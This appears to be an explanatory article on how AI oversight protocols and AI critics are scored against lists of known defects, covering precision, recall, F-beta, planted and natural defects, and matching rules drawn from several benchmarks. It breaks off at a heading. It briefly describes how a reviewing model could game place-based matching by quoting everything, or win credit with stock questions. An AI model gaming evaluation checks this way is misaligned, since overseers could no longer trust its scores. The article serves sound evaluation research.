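# Scoring AI-assisted critiques against lists of known defects

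## What it means to score an overseer by the defects it reports

In AI safety research, an overseer is a person, an AI model, or both working together, who reviews an AI system's work and reports its defects. Developers train AI systems partly on such reviews, so work with a defect the overseer misses can receive the same reward as sound work. One way to test an overseer is to give it work whose defects are already listed and compare its review with the list. In AI oversight research, this test goes back to two OpenAI studies, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024). Benchmarks for automated code review now use versions of it.

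The aim is usually to compare protocols, which are fixed ways of organising the review, such as having a person work alone or having them read an AI critique before writing their own. The AI model that writes the critique is called the critic. Everyone reviews the same work, so differences in the scores should come from the protocol, but whether they do depends a good deal on how the scoring works.

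### Why a list of faults is harder to grade than a choice

Many oversight experiments avoid the difficulty by having the overseer choose from a set of answers. McAleese and colleagues point out that earlier work on methods such as debate, in which AI models argue opposite sides in front of a judge, relied mostly on multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Grading these is trivial because the score is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. With two possible answers, random guessing scores 50% on average.

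Someone who reviews a forty-page report or a 2,000-line program returns a list, which might contain three real faults, omit seven others and include two that do not exist. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes the same problem in medicine. A specialist reading a cervical smear marks some abnormal cells correctly, misses another abnormal spot and marks a healthy one, so a single reading contains a hit, a miss and a false alarm. The standard analysis of detection experiments is designed for one outcome per trial, so statisticians developed a separate branch of it for these "free response" tasks.

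Reducing the list to one overall grade requires judgments that the grade then hides. McAleese and colleagues imagine two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes two minor quibbles and contains no outright error. Which is better depends on whether the reader cares more about the missed bug or the wasted time. The researchers therefore had raters judge separately whether a critique caught a particular known bug, whether it left out anything severe, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. They also collected an overall helpfulness rating.

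Another shortcut is to ask the overseer only whether the work is flawed. Saunders and colleagues rightly treated that verdict as a separate task from writing the critique. Almost any long piece of work has something wrong with it, so "yes" is nearly always correct, and an overseer can reach that answer by imagining a fault that isn't there.

Two readers can agree on a yes-or-no summary and still disagree about many of the individual findings. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed a hospital study in which two radiologists independently read full-body scans of 84 children and listed every lesion they saw. The radiologists agreed on whether a child had any lesions in 81 of the 84 cases, but of the 249 distinct lesions they listed, 76 appeared on only one radiologist's list. Kappa, the usual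 statistic for agreement beyond chance, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.919 for the children and about 0.82 for the lesions.

A deeper problem with the same scans is that nobody can count the true negatives, the places where the reader rightly reported nothing. A two-way choice has a known number of wrong answers to reject, but there is no fixed number of spots in a body where a lesion might have been, or of faults that a program might have had. Kappa depends on this count. Carpentier and colleagues got a kappa of −0.129, worse than chance, when they set the number of shared negatives to zero, 0.789 when they assumed 17 possible lesion sites per child, and 0.815 when they assumed 95.

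Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, fails for the same reason. Suppose a program has 2,000 lines, ten of them faulty, and every line counts as one judgment. An overseer who reports no defects is right about 1,990 lines and scores 99.5%. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, note that studies without a well-defined number of negative cases often use precision, recall and a combination of the two. These measures don't require a count of true negatives.

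### Precision, recall and F-beta

The scoring starts from a reference list, which is the set of defects that the testers recorded in advance as present in the work. They then break the overseer's review into findings. A finding is one separate claim that something is wrong, so a paragraph that complains about a wrong formula and a mislabelled chart contains two. A match is the decision that a finding and a listed defect are the same flaw, and the matcher is the person, model or program that makes this decision. Three counts follow:

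- true positives (TP): findings that match a defect on the list;
- false positives (FP): findings that match nothing on the list;
- false negatives (FN): defects on the list that no finding matches.

The term "false positive" can be misleading, because it means only that a finding matches no defect on the list, and the finding may still be valid. "Extra finding" is a more neutral term.

Two rates come out of the counts:

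precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of the overseer's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the known defects that the overseer reported. The denominators differ. Precision divides by the length of the overseer's list, recall by the length of the testers' list. (Both formulas use the same TP, which works only if each match pairs one finding with one defect. Two findings about one defect already break it.)

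Neither precision nor recall means much alone, since an overseer can raise recall just by reporting more flaws and can score 100% on precision by reporting only the one flaw they are sure of. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) ran an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at several levels of reasoning effort on *PROBE*, a benchmark of bugs in open-source software. From the lowest level to the highest, its findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636 and its recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, while its precision rose only from 6.5% to 7.1%. Across all their runs, the number of findings correlated with recall at 0.94.

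To rank protocols by a single number, evaluators commonly use F-beta. It is a weighted harmonic mean of the two rates, and the number b sets how much recall counts relative to precision:

F-beta = (1 + b²) × precision × recall / (b² × precision + recall)

Substituting the definitions of precision and recall and cancelling the common terms gives a version in raw counts:

F-beta = (1 + b²)TP / ((1 + b²)TP + b²FN + FP)

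The count form is easier to reason with because each missed defect adds b² to the denominator and each false positive adds 1. With b = 1, which gives the F1 score, a miss and a false positive weigh the same. With b = 2, a miss weighs as much as four false positives, and with b = 0.5, it weighs a quarter as much as one false positive.

The harmonic mean is preferable here to an ordinary average because it stays close to the lower of the two rates. If an overseer raises 1,000 different objections to a piece of work with ten listed defects and identifies all ten, its recall is 1.00 and its precision is 0.01. An ordinary average would give this useless review a score of about 0.5, whereas F1 is 20 / (20 + 0 + 990), or about 0.02.

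F1 can also be read as the chance-corrected agreement between the overseer's list and the reference list, assuming there are very many places where a fault might have been. Carpentier and colleagues worked out that kappa for the radiologists' lists approaches 2d / (2d + b + c) as the unknown number of shared negatives grows without limit. Here d is the number of lesions on both lists, and b and c are the numbers on only one (this b is unrelated to the weight in F-beta). If the overseer's list and the testers' reference list replace those of the radiologists, d becomes TP, b and c become FP and FN, and the formula becomes F1. The assumption of very many possible fault locations seems fair for a long program but would not be for a one-page checklist.

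### An invented example

The example below and its numbers are invented. It will come up again because its small, round counts make it easy to see what each scoring choice does.

An AI agent receives three years of trip records from a city's bicycle-hire scheme and has to find out whether a price rise reduced ridership. It returns a program and a written report. The testers hold a reference list of ten defects in this work. One is that the program counts trips that cross midnight twice. Another is that the report compares a summer month with a winter month and puts the whole difference down to the price. Three protocols review the analysis:

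- A person alone makes 5 findings, of which 4 match a listed defect.
- An AI critic alone makes 30 findings, of which 9 match.
- A person who has the critic's output to hand makes 12 findings, of which 6 match.

| Protocol | Findings | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| AI critic alone | 30 | 9 | 21 | 1 | 9/30 = 0.30 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
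| Person with critic | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6/12 = 0.50 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The person alone has the highest precision, the critic has the highest recall, and the pair falls between them on both. It is too early to name a winner, because the table already depends on three decisions that can't be seen in its figures, and a ranking would require a fourth.

### Four decisions behind the counts

A list of ten defects includes only those the testers knew about, and the analysis may well contain more. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a code review benchmark, labels one known defect in each code change and acknowledges that the change may contain others. Paina and colleagues used as their list the 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over eighteen months. They estimate that a perfect bug-finder would have a measured precision of only 26% to 47%, because it would also report many old bugs that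 maintainers fix after that period. A precision of 0.30 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how complete the list is.

Which findings count as matches also depends on the matching rule. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a study of AI models reviewing documents and code, awards a finding points for being within five lines of the listed error, for sharing words with its description, and for giving the same error type. A finding with enough points is a match. Paina and colleagues have an AI model judge whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. Suppose the bicycle program counts the midnight trips twice at line 40, and a reviewer reports that the monthly total at line 310 is too high. Under the points rule, that finding gets no points for location and may well not count as a match. Under the root-cause rule, it is a match if the double counting is the only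 thing wrong with the total.

The critic's 21 unmatched findings could be inventions, real faults that nobody had written down, or, more likely, a mixture. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) scores reviews against 150 planted errors and counts every unmatched finding as a false positive, even if it correctly identifies a defect that was already in the work. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) instead uses recall alone as its main measure, because its reference does not list every vulnerability and an unmatched finding is therefore not necessarily wrong. Counting unmatched findings as errors can greatly lower measured precision. In *PROBE*, no model's precision against the list exceeded 8.1%, yet when Paina and colleagues had a panel of AI judges examine a sample of the findings directly, the panel accepted about 85% as real bugs. They also graded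 180 of the findings by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of those where both reached a verdict.

The last decision is how to combine precision and recall, and real results can be close enough that this choice determines which method ranks higher. In *Cross-Context Review*, reviewing in a separate session from the one that produced the work had a precision of 31.5% and a recall of 27.1%, while a single-pass alternative had 26.2% and 28.3%. The separate session has the higher F1, 28.6 to 27.1, but anyone who cares only about missed errors would prefer the single-pass alternative for its higher recall.

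After choosing b, an evaluator also has to choose when to average. That study computes F1 for each reviewed item and then takes the mean, which is why its F1 of 28.6 is slightly below the 29.1 calculated from its published precision and recall. Scoring each item separately gives a short document with two findings the same influence as a long one with forty, while adding up all the counts first gives the long document more influence.

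## Building the reference list of defects

Testers can build a reference list by planting defects in the work and recording what and where each one is. They can also collect natural defects, which the work's author made unprompted. When testers plant the defects, they know exactly what is wrong, but the mix of defects is artificial. Natural defects are realistic, but testers can collect only those that somebody has already caught. Either limit can make recall on the list differ from recall on the defects an overseer would meet in practice.

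### How each source biases recall

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected natural defects from a dataset of withdrawn papers, which included the reasons for withdrawal, and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. An AI model picked out 27,233 comments that pointed to a particular section, figure, equation or table. The researchers dropped older papers and problems that nobody could check from the paper alone, which left 273. They kept only errors that the papers' authors had admitted, and checked by hand that each was still visible. The final list has 91 errors in 83 papers.

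Each filter makes the listed errors more certain but less typical of errors in science. Of the 91 errors, 37 are faulty equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated images, even after the researchers cut back the number of these images because there were so many. Only two concern the experimental set-up. Bad set-ups are surely more common than that, but they are hard to prove from a paper alone, and authors may be slower to admit them.

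A list of errors found after publication can push measured recall in either direction. These errors are probably harder to see than the ones the authors fixed before publication, but easier than the ones nobody has found yet. Suppose a piece of work has ten obvious defects and ten obscure ones, and earlier readers caught eight of the obvious ones and two of the obscure ones. Protocol A catches 90% of obvious defects and 20% of obscure ones, while protocol B catches 60% of both. On all 20 defects, A's recall is 0.55 and B's is 0.60. On the ten that earlier readers caught, A's expected recall is 0.76 and B's is still 0.60, so A looks clearly better even though its recall on all 20 is lower.

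Planting errors removes this dependence on earlier readers. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a study of how to find wrong values in datasets compiled from scientific papers, plants errors because real data has no labels showing which values are wrong. Its combined checks caught 81% of the planted errors. They caught every error of unit or scale but only 78% of copied errors. The 81% figure is a weighted average over the kinds of error, and the testers set the weights.

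Those weights can decide a ranking. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted nearly equal numbers of four kinds of error in 15 astrophysics papers: misreported citations, numerical errors, mathematical errors, and general errors such as contradictions between sections. Their own AI reviewer, Skepthical, found 70.6% of them. GPT-5.5, given a single request with a fairly short prompt, found 68.9%, not a significant difference. GPT-5.5 did better on mathematical and numerical errors, and Skepthical did better on citations and general errors. If the researchers had planted twice as many mathematical and numerical errors, GPT-5.5 would have led by about 76% to 73% at the same detection rates.

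Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested eight fuzzers, programs that feed software many unusual inputs to make it crash, and found that the median time to find a bug was shorter for planted bugs than for natural ones. The planting tool can also add bias. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) warns that bugs planted by a program that relies on static analysis (examining code without running it) inherit the limits of that analysis and may bias tests of other static analysis tools. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, raise a similar concern about using AI models to plant errors for AI reviewers, because the errors may tend to be the kinds that such models notice. In a comparison of protocols, that would raise an AI critic's score more than a person's.

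### Choosing what to plant

Most testers start with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of defect the work could contain. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, drew up 62 categories for experimental psychology, from statistical errors to conclusions that generalise too far, and sampled errors evenly across them. An even spread is convenient but may not match real papers, because nobody knows how common each kind of error is in them. Litvak considers estimating these frequencies from detection rates. If reviewers catch only 10% of one kind of error, the true number would be about ten times what they report. Litvak concedes that this method fails for any kind that no reviewer catches.

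The kind of defect also has to suit the passage. Nguyen and colleagues use a program to find the equations, theorems, proofs and paragraphs in a paper, and then allow only certain errors in each type of passage. For example, they can insert circular reasoning into a proof, or p-hacking (trying several analyses and reporting the one that looks best) into a paragraph about an experiment.

McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert bugs into model-written code, but many newer benchmarks use AI models to create the defects. A defect can be an added error, such as a flipped sign, or the deletion of something the reader needs.

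### Planting omissions

Litvak's benchmark shows why deletion is worth the effort. The errors in the first version were too basic, and AI models caught so many that the benchmark could not usefully distinguish between the models. Litvak made harder errors by deleting text. One paper lost a statistical transformation that meta-analysis (combining the results of several studies) requires, and another lost the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The final version has 100 errors, ten in each of ten open-access psychology papers. Litvak gave the papers to several general AI models and two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, and an AI judge decided which findings matched a planted error. The last column below shows the number of errors caught divided by the number of findings.

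| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Findings | Caught per 100 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 66 | 704 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (no reasoning) | 60 | 421 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 19 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 56 | 278 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 52 | 227 | 23 |
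| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | 18 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 24 |

The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Systems that wrote more findings generally caught more errors, as in *PROBE*, although GPT-5.5 caught five more errors with high reasoning than without it while writing 192 fewer findings. Reviewer3 ranks last by errors caught but first by errors caught per finding. That column does not measure precision, because Litvak did not measure false positives and the original papers had flaws of their own that a system could have reported correctly.

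Pooling the findings of the general AI models raised the number of errors caught to 91, and adding the two commercial services raised it to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. The pool would be a lot to read, since the eleven systems in the table wrote 3,641 findings, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure and exclusion. The text that remains in such a paper isn't wrong, so an overseer has to know what ought to be there. Litvak connects this to an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which AI models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given the original document.

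An omission is a fair test only if the reader needs the missing information. Many sound studies never registered their plans, and some testers would not call that a defect. Litvak answers that a careful reviewer would at least ask about unreported measures. But an overseer could also get credit by asking the same stock questions about every paper, even when the paper already answers them. Giving the overseer the original paper as well would expose this habit.

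The benchmark is small, and Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors and the AI judge's decisions but did not review them all by hand.

### Recording each defect and checking that it is one

Each entry needs a location, a description and a consequence. In the bicycle-hire example, the consequence of the double counting is the inflated monthly total. Recording it helps a matcher recognise a complaint about the total as the same flaw. A deletion leaves no faulty text to point to, so the entry should give the missing text, where it stood and the question a reader can no longer answer. Nguyen and colleagues also ask the AI model that plants an error to explain how a careful reader could verify it from the paper alone.

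Automatic checks can confirm that an edit went in correctly, but not that it created a defect. The validator that Zubeldia and colleagues use accepts an edit if the text to be replaced occurs exactly once, the replacement changes it, the citation keys stay the same and the document still compiles. One of their example edits deleted "Schechter-like" from "the Schechter-like parametric model introduced in" a cited paper. They consider the deleted word important, but the sentence is still true without it, so a reviewer who doesn't flag it has hardly missed an error.

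Nguyen and colleagues added a stricter check. A second AI model answers four questions about each edit:

- Does the new passage read as well formed?
- Is there evidence to judge it against?
- Does it contradict that evidence?
- Is it merely a typo or a cosmetic change?

One of the researchers then examined 40 of the edits that had passed. Of these, 33 were valid errors, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. If a whole list had those proportions, an overseer who found every valid error and ignored the rest would score a recall of 82.5%.

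A planted defect should also look like something the author could have written. One of the failed edits turned "5 × 10⁻⁶" into "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶", which anyone can spot without understanding the paper. A code comment that still describes the correct behaviour similarly gives away a planted bug. Whoever plants the defect should change everything that the author's own mistake would have changed.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, built a benchmark by inserting errors into papers and then filtering them extensively. They started from 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference and used no taxonomy. An AI model listed each paper's main claims and, for each one, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The researchers did this once with Gemini 2.5 Pro and once with GPT 5. A fresh instance of the same model removed errors that were self-evident or merely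 restated a limitation the paper already had, and then those it judged too easy. A program then removed edits whose original text it could not find in the paper. Finally, the researchers gave the model each altered paper, told it that one claim was broken, and discarded every error it found.

| Errors left after | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
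| Removing errors judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Removing edits with no clear location | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removing errors that the model found | 1,560 | 632 |
| Removing papers that did not compile | 1,287 | 468 |
| Keeping one error per paper | 448 | 265 |

The result is 713 pairs of a paper and an error. The check for invalid errors removed less than 1% of them, which seems too few. When people examined 59 of the final errors from each model, they judged six of Gemini's and two of GPT 5's invalid. Xi and colleagues tested five models in 2025. The best, GPT 5, found 39.1% of the errors when it could name up to ten passages per paper.

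Removing the errors that an AI model finds makes the benchmark harder, but it could badly distort a comparison between people and AI critics, because the errors that remain include ones a person would have caught but the model missed. In the bicycle example, the critic found nine of the ten listed defects. If the testers had discarded everything that a similar critic caught in a trial run, they might have kept only the tenth, and the critic's recall would have dropped from 0.90 to zero. Xi and colleagues partly address this by excluding from their ranking any result in which the same model planted the errors and looked for them, but that doesn't help if different models tend to miss the same errors.

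Choices like these make it hard to compare recall across benchmarks. The best result was 71% on Litvak's list, 71.6% on Nguyen and colleagues' list and 39.1% on *FLAWS*. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) reports 27% on a set of planted logical errors. The systems and instructions also differed, so these figures don't show which errors are hardest to find.

### How many defects to plant in each item

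The number of errors per paper varies widely. *FLAWS* has one, Zubeldia and colleagues plant four in each copy, Litvak plants ten, and Nguyen and colleagues plant between 29 and 60, with a median of 46. Putting many errors in one paper reduces the number of reviews needed, but it produces a document unlike those an overseer normally sees. It also puts short reviews at a disadvantage. On a paper with the median 46 errors, an overseer who writes ten findings, each about one defect, can reach a recall of at most 22% (10/46). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that two of the systems they tested scored poorly because they concentrate on a few high-priority comments.

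Errors in the same document might also affect whether reviewers detect each other, for example if a glaring one distracts from a subtle one. Zubeldia and colleagues checked their results for this. Reviewers detected 47% of errors when the worst of the other three in the copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, so the severity of the other errors made no measurable difference. Since every copy contained four errors, they could not tell whether the presence of other errors matters. Testing that would take 12 altered copies of each paper, with one error in each, instead of three.

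Testers may also learn less from ten errors in one paper than from ten errors spread across ten papers. Nguyen and colleagues expect a reviewer who catches one error in a paper to be more likely to catch the others, and they calculate their margins of error by resampling whole papers. Zubeldia and colleagues found little evidence of this link in the astrophysics papers they used. Resampling whole papers is still safer because it allows for a link if there is one.

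Testers should also keep a clean copy of each item so that they can measure false findings. Zubeldia and colleagues do this, alongside versions with errors of graded severity. With natural defects, the nearest equivalent is a later version in which the author has fixed the problem, though it may still contain other defects.

### One defect or four

The length of the list also depends on what counts as one defect. Suppose one of the ten listed defects in the bicycle analysis is an exclusion rule that wrongly drops every trip shorter than five minutes and corrupts three tables in the report. The testers could count only the rule, for one defect, or the rule and each table, for four.

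In the original count, the person alone found four of ten defects and the person with the critic found six. Suppose the person alone reported the rule and named all three tables, while the person with the critic missed the whole problem. If the testers count this problem as four defects instead of one, the list grows to 13. The person alone then has the higher recall, 7/13 (0.54) compared with 6/13 (0.46), although neither review has changed.

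Counting by root cause is the better default, because correcting the rule and rerunning the program would repair all three tables. It also means that the score does not depend on how many tables the author happened to include. Xi and colleagues likewise count an error once even when it affects several passages. Some workable rules are:

- Merge entries if one correction at the source would remove them all, and record the affected tables or passages as consequences.
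- Keep an entry separate if it would survive that correction. If one of the three tables also has a mislabelled column, that is a second defect.
- Merge copies of the same mistake, such as one wrong formula pasted into five places, and list every location. Anyone who learns of one copy can search for the rest.
- Split an entry that contains two mistakes with different corrections. "The analysis drops short trips and compares a summer month with a winter month" is two defects, and an overseer who reports only the months has found one of them.
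- Treat a wrong conclusion as a consequence if it follows properly from the corrupted tables. List it separately if the reasoning would be faulty even with correct tables.

After merging, a rule that ruins half the report counts the same as a mislabelled axis. If that matters, testers can give the rule's entry a larger weight for severity.

Natural defects need more of this editing than planted ones because the testers are working from someone else's description. A withdrawal notice may combine several mistakes, and Xi and colleagues note that these notices often don't identify the exact error.

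Testers should settle the boundaries of each entry before they read any reviews, or they may draw them to fit what a favoured protocol found. Where an entry could reasonably be drawn in two ways, they can calculate recall both ways. If the protocols' order changes, the list is too ambiguous to rank them on recall.

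## Deciding whether a reported flaw is a listed flaw

Once the reference list is final, testers divide each critique into findings and match them against the list. The way they do either step can change the ranking of protocols, even if the critiques and the list stay the same.

### Splitting a critique into findings

Precision depends on how many findings a tester counts in a paragraph. Suppose the AI critic writes this about the bicycle analysis: "Line 40 adds a trip to both days if it crosses midnight. The monthly totals are therefore too high. July is the worst month. Count each trip once, on the day it starts." A tester could record one finding by counting flaws or four by counting statements.

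In the original count, nine of the critic's 30 findings matched, for a precision of 0.30, while the person with the critic had a precision of 0.50. Suppose the critic uses three statements for each correct finding and one for each of the other 21. Counting statements instead of findings then gives 27 correct out of 48, a precision of 0.56, even though the critic has found nothing new. If the person with the critic writes one statement per finding, their precision stays at 0.50 and is now lower than the critic's.

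AI models tend to write longer critiques than people do. *The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MetaCritique, an early method for scoring critiques by precision and recall. The method uses GPT-4 to split each critique into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Critiques written by models averaged 8.10 units, compared with 3.31 for those written by people.

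For precision, GPT-4 decides whether each unit in the critique is factually correct. For recall, it decides whether the critique states or implies each unit of a reference critique, which GPT-4 also wrote. The two rates therefore don't share a single count of true positives. A sensible suggestion or an accurate description of the work also raises precision as much as a discovered error does, so this precision is a poor measure of how well an overseer finds defects.

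Later benchmarks mostly ask for a list instead of splitting free text afterwards. *FLAWS* (Xi and colleagues) asks for up to ten quoted passages, with the most serious error first. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 601 code reviews from Python projects, extracts a file, a line number and a comment for each defect a model reports. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still splits free text, but has a model extract only the core arguments. This deliberately leaves nitpicks out of the denominator of precision, so an overseer who adds ten of them to one real defect loses no precision, although somebody still has to read them.

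Testers need a rule for counting findings even if the form has one box per finding, because an overseer can put two complaints in one box or spread one complaint over two. The rule should mirror the one for the reference list. A finding is a claim that something is wrong and needs its own correction, and its location, evidence, consequence and suggested fix count as part of that claim. Praise and summaries don't count as findings, but a question does if it implies a specific fault, as in "Why does line 40 add some trips to both days?"

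Splitting too finely can also lower recall. If one fragment is "line 40 is wrong" and the next is "some trips count towards two days", a matcher who sees them separately may reject both.

### One defect, five findings and six rules

Suppose the entry on the reference list is "Line 40 counts trips that cross midnight twice, which inflates the monthly totals", and the recorded correction is to count each trip once, on the day it starts. Nothing else is wrong with the totals, and the program handles trips with no end time properly. Six possible match rules, running roughly from loose to strict, are:

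- **Same place:** the finding points to within five lines of the defect.
- **Similar wording:** more than half the words line up with those of the entry, by a measure explained below.
- **Same flaw:** the finding describes the mistake in the entry.
- **Same cause:** whatever the finding complains about results from that mistake.
- **Same correction:** the finding proposes or plainly implies the recorded correction.
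- **Passes a test:** someone who acts on the finding produces a program that counts a trip from 23:50 to 00:10 exactly once.

The table applies them to five invented findings. "Depends" means that the result depends on whoever revises the program.

| Finding | Place | Wording | Flaw | Cause | Correction | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Line 40 adds a ride from 23:50 to 00:10 to both days." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
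| "Line 40 counts overnight trips twice, so delete them all." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The monthly totals at line 310 are higher than the number of trips in the raw data." | No | No | No | Yes | No | Depends |
| "Line 40 counts trips that have no end time twice, which inflates the monthly totals." | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Depends |
| "Check the statistics." | No | No | No | No | No | Depends |

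Three findings match by place, two by flaw and three by cause. The wording and correction rules each match one finding, so they give this critique the same score, but the findings are different. The one matched by wording is the only one of the five findings that makes a false claim about the program.

The choice of rule can also change how the protocols rank. Suppose the testers originally matched by place, and the critic gave the wrong reason in four of its nine matches. Under the same-flaw rule, the critic's recall would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. If all six matches from the person with the critic still counted, that protocol would have the highest recall, at 0.60.

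### Matching by place and wording

Matching findings to listed flaws by location takes little effort and gives the same answer every time. But it accepts a finding that points to the right line for the wrong reason, and rejects one that describes the flaw correctly without saying where it is. It also works badly for omissions.

Guo and colleagues match comments by location and wording. The location score gives 70% of its weight to being in the right file, 15% to how close the line number is, and 15% to being in the right block of changed code. They average this score with BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share. They score each comment against every listed comment and count it as a match if its highest average exceeds a set cutoff.

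This formula makes it hard to choose a good cutoff. A comment on exactly the right line that shares no phrases with the listed one scores (1.00 + 0) / 2 = 0.50. A comment far away in the same file, also with no shared phrases, gets 0.70 for the file and 0.015 for the line number, so it scores (0.715 + 0) / 2, or about 0.36. A cutoff of 0.35 would accept every comment in the right file, whatever it was about, while a cutoff of 0.50 would reject a comment on exactly the right line unless it reused some of the human reviewer's phrases.

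Correct comments often don't reuse the wording of the listed flaw. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to a messaging library that was meant to reject badly shaped keyboard layouts. A human reviewer noticed that the new code looked inside the rows before checking that they were rows, so the input `[1]` would crash it. OpenAI's Codex reported the same flaw and gave the same input. The BLEU-4 score for the two comments was zero. A similarity score based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, was only about 55 out of 100.

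*FLAWS* uses a different measure of wording. Xi and colleagues count the fewest words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other, and then compute:

similarity = 1 − (number of word edits) / (number of words in the longer passage)

A similarity above 0.5 is a match. The method also compares each passage with every run of consecutive sentences in the other, so quoting one sentence of a three-sentence error is enough for a match. In the table above, the false finding about missing end times has 15 words and is four edits from the entry, so its similarity is 1 − 4/15, or 0.73.

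Xi and colleagues chose this measure partly because it accounts for word order, which matters for pairs such as "algorithm A is better than B" and "algorithm B is better than A". But those sentences differ by only two edits in six words, so their similarity is 0.67 and they would still match. This does little harm in *FLAWS*, where both passages are quotations from the same paper and the measure only has to show whether the model quoted the right part, but the same measure would be a bad way to compare two people's descriptions of a flaw.

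Because some correct quotations fail the edit measure, *FLAWS* also asks an AI model whether the quoted passage and the listed one are the same excerpt. It instructs the model not to assess whether the quoted text is an error. The error counts as found if either method finds a match. This procedure is a place rule because neither method checks the reason.

In one of their examples, the paper is about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's papers. In the original, a reviewer's bid doubles the score that decides who reviews a paper. The planted error changes the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. Grok 4 quoted the altered formula as the sixth of its seven passages. The quote passed the edit similarity test with a score of 0.62, but the AI judge rejected it. Grok 4 got credit only because passing one test is enough.

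The list of locations for that error also includes five passages that the altered formula makes wrong. One of them summarizes the main result, that undetected colluders get up to 30% of the papers they want. Anyone who quoted that sentence would get credit, even if their complaint was that the dataset was too small. Listing these passages is fairer to someone who noticed only the error's effects, but it also creates more chances to get credit for a wrong reason.

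Xi and colleagues tried the two methods on 190 model outputs before building the benchmark. People who checked the outputs by hand judged that 42 had found the planted error. The edit measure accepted 48, the AI judge accepted 41, and 56 were accepted by at least one of the two. (These counts follow from the published precision and recall.) The measured detection rate therefore ranged from 22% to 29%, depending on the rule. The AI judge's total was one below the human total, but it included only 26 of the 42 outputs that people had accepted. Xi and colleagues chose to count an output if either method accepted it, because that rule recovered 38 of the 42. In a later check on 253 outputs from the benchmark itself, the rule accepted 68 and people accepted 63, a much smaller gap than the earlier 56 to 42.

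### How many findings get a chance to match

A model can easily exploit a place rule by quoting everything. To prevent this, Xi and colleagues limit each quotation to the length of the longest listed passage for that error, and they score only the first k passages on the model's ranked list. Here k is the number of passages a human reviewer has time to check. At k = 3, a model succeeds if any of its top three passages matches.

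| Model | Found at k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Median passages returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Grok 4 beats DeepSeek when only the first passage counts, ties with it when the first three count, and loses by almost 12 percentage points when the first ten count. DeepSeek usually returned about twice as many passages, so it had more chances to match a listed flaw. The ranking of these 2025 models is out of date, but the same reversal could happen between a person who writes five findings and a critic that writes 30.

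Top-k scoring is a sensible way to compare critiques if reading time is the limit. It requires every overseer to rank their findings, which people don't usually do unless asked. It also caps recall when the work has many defects, so it works best for papers with one planted error.

### Matching by meaning

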